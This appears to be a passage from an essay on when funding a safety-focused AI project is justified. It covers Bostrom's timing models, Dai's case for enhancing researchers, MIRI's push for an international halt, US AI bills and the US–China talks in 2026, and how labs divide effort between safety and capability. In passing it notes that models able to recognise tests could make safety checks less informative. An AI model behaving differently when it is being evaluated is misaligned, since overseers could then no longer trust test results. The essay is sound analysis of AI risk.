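An impressive demonstration is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that one in 10,000 ventures promising to outrun the world could do it, and that a demonstration like Engelbart's is 100 times as likely to come from a venture that can as from one that can't. After seeing it, an investor should put the chance at about 1%. The demonstration would have to be about 2,000 times as likely to justify the 17% in the table.

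An ordinary investor could be very happy with a 1% chance of being first, because if the company fails, the investor loses only the stake. Someone who funds AI for safety's sake can't reason like that, because the project may also make other projects less safe. If r is 10% and s is 20%, a project with a 1% chance of being first is worth funding only if it lowers others' safety by less than about 0.1 percentage points. A small project may well do that little harm, but its funder has to be right about that, because the benefit is too small to make up for more.

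Yudkowsky thought AI would differ from Engelbart's tools in recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. An AI that improves itself uses its gains directly to make further improvements, whereas Engelbart's tools still needed people to use them. Hanson didn't see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. He also listed conditions that keep competitors from getting far ahead of one another, including information leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's products.

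So far, AI developers have been closer together than in the UberTool story. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. One project could still pull away later, once AI does most of the research. But if several projects reach superintelligence at about the same time and none can stop the others, it matters much less who is first, because the world has to survive all of them. Funding a somewhat safer project then adds another risk unless it also makes the others safer.

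### Knowing that the project is safer

Legg and Nesov disagreed mostly about s. The inequality shows why it made sense for Nesov to accept a known 1% chance of success when disaster was otherwise 99.9% probable. If r is only 0.1%, the project can't lower it by more than 0.1 percentage points, however much it harms other projects' chances. So if s is 1%, a 10% chance of being first is always enough to justify funding the project.

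But Nesov's 1% had to be known. When somebody proposed a faster or more practical approach, he wanted to ask why they believed it had any chance of success, and how they knew this wasn't wishful thinking. He objected to treating ignorance as a probability. Somebody who doesn't know why a design would fail may feel that it has a 20% chance of success, but that feeling is very weak evidence about the design. He didn't object to odd plans, and would have built superintelligent clusters of lobsters if doing so would lead to a good outcome.

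A funder could try to include this doubt in the estimate. If there is a 10% chance that the project's whole approach is sound, in which case s is 20%, and a 90% chance that it is hopeless, then s is 2% overall. The funder has to examine the rivals just as sceptically before deciding against the project because 2% is lower than an r of 10%. If careful work without a theory is nearly hopeless, careless work is presumably at least as bad.

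Both r and s could then be close to zero, in which case it hardly matters who wins and funding the project is pointless. It would be better to spend the money on anything that raises r even slightly, whether by paying for theory or by giving theorists more time.

Someone who is very optimistic about all developers also has little reason to fund the project for safety's sake. One commenter cited a 2008 survey of global catastrophic risks that apparently put the risk of an AI disaster by 2100 at 5%. If we read this as r = 95%, even a perfectly safe project is only 5 points safer. With 2 points of harm, it would need a 29% chance of being first. Legg's argument is strongest between these two positions, where careless developers would probably cause a disaster but a careful one has a much better chance of avoiding it, even without a theory. That is possible, but showing it requires evidence that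 the careful project is safer than the others, not just that AI is dangerous in general.

The people who know the project best are also the most likely to overestimate its safety. Another commenter accepted that it can be right to cut back on precautions to beat somebody more reckless, but warned that people go wrong by applying this argument in a biased way. Even honest errors can mislead a funder if the most optimistic group is the one that asks for money. Suppose that ten groups each have a 10% chance of being safe, the same as everyone else, and each estimates its own chance with a typical error of 5 percentage points. The most optimistic group will then estimate about 18% on average.

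The harm to others, d, is easy to underestimate because it happens outside the project. Goertzel and Pitt considered part of it when comparing open and closed development. An open project gets criticism from more people, but somebody unscrupulous could take its code and develop it in private. They noted that terrorists seldom have the skills to turn public knowledge into advanced technology, but they could not estimate how long that would offer protection. A closed project can also lose control of its work if somebody takes over its leadership or a member defects. They preferred openness but thought it impossible to weigh these risks rigorously.

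A new project can also make the race closer and tempt its rivals to take fewer precautions, as in the models of Armstrong and colleagues. But d could be negative. If the project develops safety methods that its rivals adopt, or persuades them to be more careful, it can be worth funding even if it never wins. The founders of some AI companies have relied on both this argument and Legg's. In either case, the funder should ask for evidence that rivals will actually become safer, because a project can easily claim influence that nobody can measure.

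### How much safety research is enough?

A project with money still has to decide when to stop preparing and build. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, apparently the blogger Yvain (better known as Scott Alexander), asked Yudkowsky how much Friendliness research a project needed before going full speed ahead had a better expected result than doing more research. He argued that an AI built with incomplete knowledge of Friendliness was more likely to be friendly than one built by somebody who had never thought about it, so a project had no reason to continue the research past the last moment when it could still be confident of beating its competitors. He concluded that Yudkowsky must have a very low opinion of his competitors if he meant to continue until he was fully satisfied.

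In terms of the inequality, a project that has already entered should make

w × (s − r + d)

as large as possible. Suppose that r is 10%, d is 2 points, and another year of research would add 5 points to s but lower w from 30% to 20%. If s is already 20%, the year reduces the product from 3.6 to 3.4 points, so it is slightly better to go ahead now. If s is only 10%, the year raises the product from 0.6 to 1.4 points, so the project should keep working on safety. Losing the race costs little when you aren't much safer than whoever beats you.

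The project is worth funding at all only if the product also exceeds d, and neither 0.6 nor 1.4 does. A funder could reasonably decline such a project and reconsider it once its team had a better idea of how to make the AI safe.

Yudkowsky did have a low opinion of his reckless competitors. He replied that anyone much cleverer and better informed than he had been in 2002 would see the danger and stop. He expected the rest to waste much of their time on vague and frustrating methods, which gave careful people a chance. He called this hope the last thread on which humanity's doom hung.

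Another commenter replied that this was less comforting than it seemed. Intelligent people can have different values, and some are willing to take larger risks with other people's lives. An able and moral person may also work for an institution that pressures them to act against their own judgment. This commenter has been closer to the truth. Legg understood the arguments in 2008 and later co-founded a leading AI company. Other developers have also continued while openly discussing the danger, so a project can't count on its best-informed rivals to stop.

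### When waiting has a cost

Everything so far has treated a good outcome as equally valuable whenever it arrives. In a 2026 working paper, Nick Bostrom considers what changes if more people die the longer we wait. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a friendly superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

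In his simplest model, people alive today can expect another 40 years of life without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

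The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. It doesn't show that launching now is better than launching later, and for that Bostrom has a second model. The chance of catastrophe falls at a steady rate k as people work on safety, while the population dies at the yearly rate m₀ = 1/40. After a successful launch the death rate is m₁ = 1/1,400. By his formula, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to

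(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k),

and to launch at once if it is already lower. The waiting times below are Bostrom's.

| How much the risk falls each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is 50% | Wait if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
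| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the first column are shares of the remaining risk, so at 10% a year, a 20% risk falls to 18% in a year. These delays are short for anyone who wants to finish a safety theory first, and the risks at launch are surprisingly high. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best choice in this model is to launch with a 19% chance that everyone dies.

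Yet the model does little to justify funding a project when rivals have only a 10% chance of a good outcome. At a 90% risk of a bad outcome, waiting is best as long as safety improves by more than about 0.2% a year. If it improves by 10% a year, the best delay is about 15 years. A project that makes superintelligence arrive sooner would then do harm even by Bostrom's standard.

If safety research has stalled completely, an earlier arrival counts in the project's favour. At r = 10%, bringing superintelligence forward by a year adds about 2.5 years to the average person's expected life in this model. Raising the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point adds 14 years, so arriving a year earlier is worth about 0.18 points. That lowers the 17% threshold in the funding inequality to about 15%, which would rarely change the decision unless it was already close.

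Other assumptions can reverse the results. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before and safety doesn't improve, it is never worth accepting a 50% risk. Without this discounting, it is best to launch immediately, and the same is true with discounting if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now. Bostrom also notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier.

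Bostrom's most useful addition for a funder is a model in which the rate of safety progress changes over time. He expects moderate progress before AGI exists and a "safety windfall" once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. Progress would then be very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and slower after that as the easier problems ran out. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

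That seems to support funding a capable project without a theory, because the project would do much of its safety work at the end, but it would need time to do that work. Bostrom thinks that a leader using up its own lead to take extra precautions is a relatively attractive kind of pause, since the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. Funding a strong new competitor gives the leader less time for these precautions, and the competitor may have no lead to use. So the argument for speed applies better to a project that is already well ahead than to one that would join a close race.

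The windfall is also an assumption. Researchers have learned a lot by testing existing systems, but models that recognise tests could make the final checks less informative when they matter most. In another version of the model, developers run repeated safety tests and launch sooner if the system passes. Bostrom warns that these tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results. A funder should find out who can order a pause, and what would happen if investors objected, before paying for a project that promises one.

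### Whose lives count?

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he warns that a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or by letting hardware improve until progress resumes in a dangerous jump. Readers have still taken the paper as a case for going ahead. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised it in his newsletter by saying superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*), although he also mentioned the argument for slowing down near the end.

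The mathematician Olle Häggström expected something like this. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of making a striking case for speed while leaving himself room to retreat by saying it was only a calculation from one moral view. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish that calculation first and leaving future generations for later work. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk, though he doesn't require everyone's agreement, since that would amount to a ban. A private funder plainly doesn't have that majority support.

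In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's count of healthy years leaves out much of what existing people care about, such as their children having happy lives and the world not ending. Bostrom replied that he discusses concern for children, and that people who want more time for their children's sake may be balanced by people who want their parents saved soon. He doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it could be one part of a more complicated moral view and is worth studying separately.

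Another critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very small chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a good objection to using the calculation alone, but a weaker one to Bostrom's more modest claim that the deaths of existing people should count for something. Other commenters argued that, judging by how people spend and vote, most care much more about their living relatives than about the distant future. Even so, someone who gives the future only modest weight may refuse a risk that looks attractive in a count of life-years.

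*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) takes humanity's survival as the goal and compares the risk from launching AI with the risk that something else ends humanity while we wait. Suppose that other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and that safety work lowers the risk from AI by 10% a year. We should then launch when the AI risk is about 0.9%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model. If the risk is 20% now, that means waiting about 29 years instead of eight months. Nobody knows the true background risk, and a higher one would justify launching sooner. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

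Binder also found that selfish people who want to save their own lives should accept larger risks than humanity should. If such people run the rival projects, they may respond to better safety methods by launching sooner, so spreading those methods may not always reduce the danger. The alternative use of the money in the funding inequality would then raise r by less than the funder hoped, which makes the careful project look somewhat better.

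## When is it better to work for delay or for more able researchers?

A funder who turns down the careful project could pay for safety theory instead, but a few more theorists won't change much if AI will arrive long before anyone can finish the theory. The money might then do more good if spent on delaying AI, or on producing people who are better at the work than anyone alive.

A delay is valuable because every safety researcher gets the extra time. If 1,000 people work on AI safety, postponing superintelligence by one day gives them about 2.7 more years of research combined. Someone who campaigns for a year would then contribute more than an additional researcher would in that year if the campaigning delayed superintelligence by more than about nine hours. A delay also helps with steps that must be done in sequence, which extra researchers can't speed up. It is much less clear that a campaigner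 can delay superintelligence by even nine hours, or that trying does no harm.

### Are people clever enough?

In 2011 Wei Dai argued for both delay and abler researchers. He assumed that humanity will eventually want a friendly superintelligence, because otherwise an unfriendly one will probably appear or civilisation will collapse. But people don't have to build it soon, or with the abilities they have now. If the job took at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there would be little point in starting today.

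Dai thought that people are at best barely clever enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if building a friendly one took no more ability. He therefore considered success unlikely even with unlimited money, and thought anyone who tried ran a high risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident or helping somebody else build one.

He expected this risk to rise and then fall as the builders become more able. People with too little ability can't build a superintelligence at all, so they don't pose this risk. Very able people can build one and make it safe. The risk is highest among people who can build one but can't make it safe.

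Suppose, for illustration, that today's best builders have even odds of building a superintelligence of some kind, that each step up in ability multiplies those odds by ten, and that the odds of building a safe one are always a hundred times lower.

| Builders' ability | Can build some superintelligence | Can build a safe one | Would build an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step below today's best | 9% | 0.1% | 9% |
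| Today's best | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| One step above | 91% | 9% | 82% |
| Two steps above | 99% | 50% | 49% |
| Three steps above | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |

Slightly cleverer builders are more dangerous here, because they can finish a superintelligence but can't yet make it safe. Dai therefore combined enhancement with an attempt to delay all significant AI projects until the abler researchers were ready. Cleverer people may also be better at recognising that they aren't ready, an advantage the table leaves out.

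The result depends on how much harder it is to build a safe superintelligence than to build any superintelligence. If the odds of building a safe one were half the odds of building any, the risk of an accident would never exceed about 17%. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate that Friendliness adds 10% to the work has little reason to wait for more able researchers.

Dai suggested cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. Drugs or surgery might help people already alive, and researchers might learn to copy a human brain into a computer and then improve the copy. He thought that if one of these methods led to disaster, human values would be more likely to have some influence on what followed than after a disaster with AI.

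All of this is slow. MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon (2024), reports in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, or around 2032. Even if somebody had begun selecting embryos as soon as Dai published his argument, the oldest children would be only about 20 by then.

Copying brains may take longer still. One commenter on the update thought it was many decades away, and extremely dangerous AI probably only a few years. Another wanted to start training researchers to copy brains anyway, so that they could make full use of a pause if one came. This makes sense if the pause is likely to be short, but there would be time to train them later if the pause were indefinite.

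People in that discussion also disagreed about whether an improved human mind would be safe. One worried that even the nicest person could accidentally wipe everybody out after running for millions of subjective years with superhuman abilities. Another suggested copying many different people and improving them slowly, so that none gets far ahead of the rest. Such minds should also be better at avoiding mistakes, and it is hard to see why anyone would trust an AI if even they can't be trusted.

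Companies have meanwhile found a much faster way to add research ability, which is to use AI. This raises many projects' ability at once, with no delay in place. If AI also helps more with capability than with safety, it widens the gap that makes Dai's middle range dangerous.

### Who would do the stopping?

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a deliberate delay was impossible. He argued that opponents of cloning can get most of what they want by keeping it rare, but a ban on self-improving AI fails if anybody builds one even once. As computing power grew, even a lone hacker in a basement would eventually be able to build such an AI, so no ban could last. He suggested that supporters of a ban first get rid of nuclear weapons worldwide as a test case, because those have few or no civilian uses.

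He also thought a failed ban would do harm. Researchers could no longer share ideas about Friendly AI openly, and AI projects would disappear from public view. The projects that continued would be less likely to care about safety. A ban would also slow AI research more than it slowed computing, so whoever eventually built AI would have more hardware and could succeed with less understanding.

He thought milder regulation was almost as bad, because no court could check whether a design was friendly. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code (code in well-separated parts). Programmers who don't understand the idea would write code that only looks modular. He preferred selective support partly because it does some good however few people join in, whereas a ban does nothing until its supporters have a lot of political power.

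Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that this trusted researchers too much. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations rather than $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. He expected these organisations to choose the AIs' values to suit themselves, whatever their researchers wanted. He thought only a strong public movement and a government agency could make them consider everybody else.

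Hibbard was right about the hardware, which greatly weakens Yudkowsky's objection, at least for now. Governments can find a data centre full of specialised chips far more easily than a hacker in a basement. Nuclear weapons are also a less discouraging precedent than Yudkowsky implied, since only nine countries have them after eighty years. With AI, however, even one exception could be enough to make controls fail.

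The advantage from hardware may not last either. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 advanced chips today, and better chips and methods halve that number every year, it will take about 100 ten years from now. A halt would then also have to cover research on chips and methods, or people would have to finish the work it was meant to allow within a few years.

### Why MIRI stopped putting theory first

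Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, now campaigns for the worldwide halt that he once thought impossible. From 2013, it mainly looked for a theory of how an AI could reason about itself and keep its goals. In 2017, it shifted to new research directions that involved much more engineering. By December 2020, Soares had concluded that this second effort had "largely failed". MIRI then spent two years looking for a better plan.

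In the 2024 update, Bourgon explained why MIRI no longer expected to finish in time. The field's understanding fell far short of what aligning a smarter-than-human system would probably take. Nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress, and most other researchers were working on something else or assuming away the central difficulties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of his colleagues enough that they thought dangerous AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms.

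Politicians and the public had also surprised MIRI by taking the danger seriously. Bourgon described a Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought political efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse.

MIRI therefore made its main goal an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them from careless or malicious users. If governments won't agree to that yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

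Yudkowsky and Soares had by then reached much the same position as Dai. Bourgon reports that they think people should first enhance human intelligence and leave technical alignment to the smarter people who result, rather than attempt it at their present level of ability. Soares also thinks this would be easier to regulate, because officials would struggle to judge when AI had become safe enough to resume developing it, but could tell fairly easily whether somebody had succeeded in copying or enhancing a human mind.

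One staff member dissented in the same document, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at politics and that nobody had the technical evidence that would persuade government advisers and company leaders. The dissenter also doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years. Almost three years later, Congress hasn't passed any of the major bills on frontier AI.

MIRI has since become blunter. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI's aim was to get major powers to shut down frontier development everywhere. MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely in its end-of-year update unless governments act together to suspend frontier research. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in their 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

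Soares described a more specific plan to the Brazilian magazine Exame in *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026). Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so he wants the United States and China to treat these chips like the material for nuclear bombs, tracking their locations and monitoring them internationally. He thinks an agreement between those two countries would be enough to stop everyone else. He compared the companies' safety teams to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory, which helps with the fumes but doesn't make the potion of immortality work.

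MIRI's failure to find a theory is some evidence that nobody will find one soon, but not very strong evidence, because MIRI was a small organisation that tried only a few approaches. Its 2024 judgement predates AI systems that can solve famous mathematical problems. Such systems could speed up parts of the theory, but they could also bring dangerous AI closer.

### When is a halt worth attempting?

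A campaign for a halt could fail and leave the world worse off, as Yudkowsky warned in 2001. Let r be the chance of a good outcome if nobody attempts a halt, g the chance after a successful one, and c the reduction in r if the attempt fails. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above

c / (g − r + c).

Suppose r is 1%, which is roughly MIRI's view, and a successful halt would raise it to 50%. A failed attempt can lower r by at most 1 point, so a 2% chance of success is enough to justify trying. MIRI can therefore consistently campaign for a halt even though it thinks one is very unlikely.

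Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That makes r about 75%. If a successful halt would raise r to 85% and a failed attempt would lower it by 5 points, the attempt needs a 33% chance of success to be worthwhile. Soares argues in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that many AI researchers now accept at least a 10% chance of extinction from a rush to superintelligence. If r is 90% and a failed attempt would lower it by 2 points, even an attempt at a halt that would remove all the danger needs a 17% chance of success.

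Amodei does reject a halt. In an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he expects great benefits from the technology. He also believes that safe AI is possible, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His concern about authoritarian states applies to a halt that binds only democracies, but not to the agreement Soares proposes, which would bind China too. Amodei's stronger objection to Soares's proposal is that nobody will get such an agreement.

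A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update raised a different concern, that MIRI would probably have little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical research. The harm would be large only if that research was going to solve the problem, and MIRI thinks it wasn't.

Amodei wants a legal speed limit instead. One of his ideas is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This would allow at most four to six generations a year, however fast the AI worked. But if automated research made each generation advance AI as much as a year of research does now, AI would still improve four to six times as fast as today. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI similarly objects that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

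Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a more basic objection, that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a given model will become. Regulators who approve models one at a time might just be officially approving dangerous development. Yudkowsky made nearly the same complaint about regulation in 2001, but Westover and Sheffield use it to argue for halting dangerous development.

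### Limits on capability growth in late 2026

No American law yet limits how fast AI may improve. The table lists the main measures and proposals, with their effect on a single American project.

| Measure | Status | Effect on one project |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord with AI companies | Signed in September, voluntary | Auditors check its safety, but its rivals can go as fast as they like |
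| State laws | In force in California, starting in New York in January 2027 | It must publish safety plans and report incidents, at any speed |
| Common limits among companies | Proposed, with no figures or date | It could slow down alongside the rivals that joined |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | It and its American rivals might have to limit their growth |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | It could not lawfully build superintelligence in the United States |
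| US–China talks | Continuing | None so far |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the common limits. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, companies would agree not to pass certain thresholds until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do after further training to carry out tasks.

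The SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards controlling the speed of development without banning it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into a model. The Center could also require meaningful human oversight of the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This would help a project that wants to spend more on safety, because its domestic rivals would have to slow down too.

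The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At the rate METR measured, AI time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time, from about 27 hours to roughly five months of full-time human work.

The bill also has to become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 representatives and 56 senators, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI. To override a veto, Democrats would need votes from about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators, and so far the bill has one Republican sponsor.

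Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily halt some advanced AI development and punish reckless violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The bill also calls for international agreements, without which foreign projects could continue.

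The talks with China haven't produced such an agreement. In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on superintelligence (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the two presidents agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

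Bessent also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That week the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Tracking chips is part of what Soares wants, but the purpose of these restrictions is to stay ahead of China. If Congress limited American companies without an agreement with China, a careful American project could slow down only by about as much as its lead over the closest Chinese project.

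## How have AI developers divided their effort in practice?

AI companies still decide for themselves how much effort to put into safety. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all gave safety as a reason for building advanced AI, or at least for not leaving it to others. Their companies are therefore a good test of whether a company can stay careful while racing its competitors.

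### Why the founders built

In 2009, Shane Legg proposed that funders back several capable teams and turn to safety once one of them made serious progress. The next year he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The company's stated aim was to "solve intelligence". In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

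OpenAI began as an alternative to Google. In a May 2015 email that became public years later through a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That December, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about a race that left no time for safety precautions, and promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that came close to AGI first.

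All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo (2026). In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave that position to others. Anthropic also hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals match its safety practices to avoid looking worse.

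Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* calls a safety-focused startup. The company planned to develop safety and capability in parallel, writing in its launch statement that it would "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It planned to sell nothing until it had a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure wouldn't set its priorities.

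Google's ownership of one safety-minded company helped prompt the founding of a second, and people who left the second founded the other two. Each group may have been right to think it would be more careful than the others. But any later group can make the same argument, and each one that acts on it adds a competitor to the race. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, an added competitor usually makes disaster more likely.

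### What the public figures count

Headcount is the most direct measure of a company's priorities. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, gives her total as roughly 373 full-time safety staff, or about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

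Olson has not disclosed the counting method, so outsiders cannot check this figure. Its meaning depends heavily on whether it includes people who moderate content, write policy or test models for dangerous abilities. Companies also vary widely around the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three.

If those numbers come from the same count, DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 safety staff between them. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, so even if all 170 worked there, they would make up less than 6% of its staff. This seems low for a company whose founders wanted to put safety first, and a narrow definition probably explains part of it. Someone who trains Claude both to behave well and to write better code might not count as safety staff.

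Another analyst tried to measure what share of the companies' published research is about safety. The analyst collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, none later than 2025, and used a language model to classify each as safety research or not from its title alone. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

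The fall in Anthropic's safety share may not be real. The analysis covered the company's main research page, and a reader listed more than a dozen safety posts that had appeared only on its separate alignment site. Another reader pointed out that companies publish very little of the work that makes their leading models more capable, so a count of publications misses most of the capability work it's supposed to compare with safety work. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look smaller.

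Across the field, one rough estimate based on safety organisations' research agendas and output put the number of people working full-time in technical AI safety at about 600 in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked full-time in non-technical safety, up from 100. The figures for Anthropic and DeepMind may be too low, and many other people work on safety some of the time. On these numbers, the number of technical safety staff grew by about 26% a year. Anthropic's total staff grew tenfold between December 2023 and May 2026.

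None of these estimates covers Safe Superintelligence, and none counts money or computing power. Computing power may be the best measure now that AI does so much of the research, since ten safety researchers with many AI agents could get more done than a hundred without them. But it is hard to work out what share goes to safety when a developer's total is uncertain. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. If DeepMind announced that its safety researchers used the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, that could be anywhere from 2% to 5% of its total.

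### The 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike of OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years, and OpenAI publicly promised computing power for the work. They wrote that nobody had a solution yet, and that existing methods such as learning from human feedback would not be enough.

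The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run many copies of its work using vast computing power. Before anyone could rely on it, the team would have to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help judge them. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods could detect them. The plan left much of the safety work to AI, but it needed a lot of human work and computing power first.

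In July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% "of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to making superintelligent AI safe. The pledge excluded any compute acquired later and did not specify how much the researchers would get each year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites someone familiar with the team's work who said nobody ever explained this to them. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

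The difference is large for a fast-growing company. The table shows what share of each year's total the pledge would require if OpenAI's computing power doubled every year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

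Even on the most generous of the three readings, the promise would have covered only about 5% of OpenAI's computing power over the four years, and on the other two, 1.3%.

According to the half-dozen people Kahn interviewed, the team never received close to 20%, and managers routinely turned down its requests for capacity beyond its quarterly budget. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

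All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike publicly backed them up when he resigned, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI's best defence is that its announcement committed the computing power to the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company could have counted. But OpenAI also called the Superalignment team its main research bet in that announcement, and it would be odd to keep the promise through other teams while leaving that team short of computing power.

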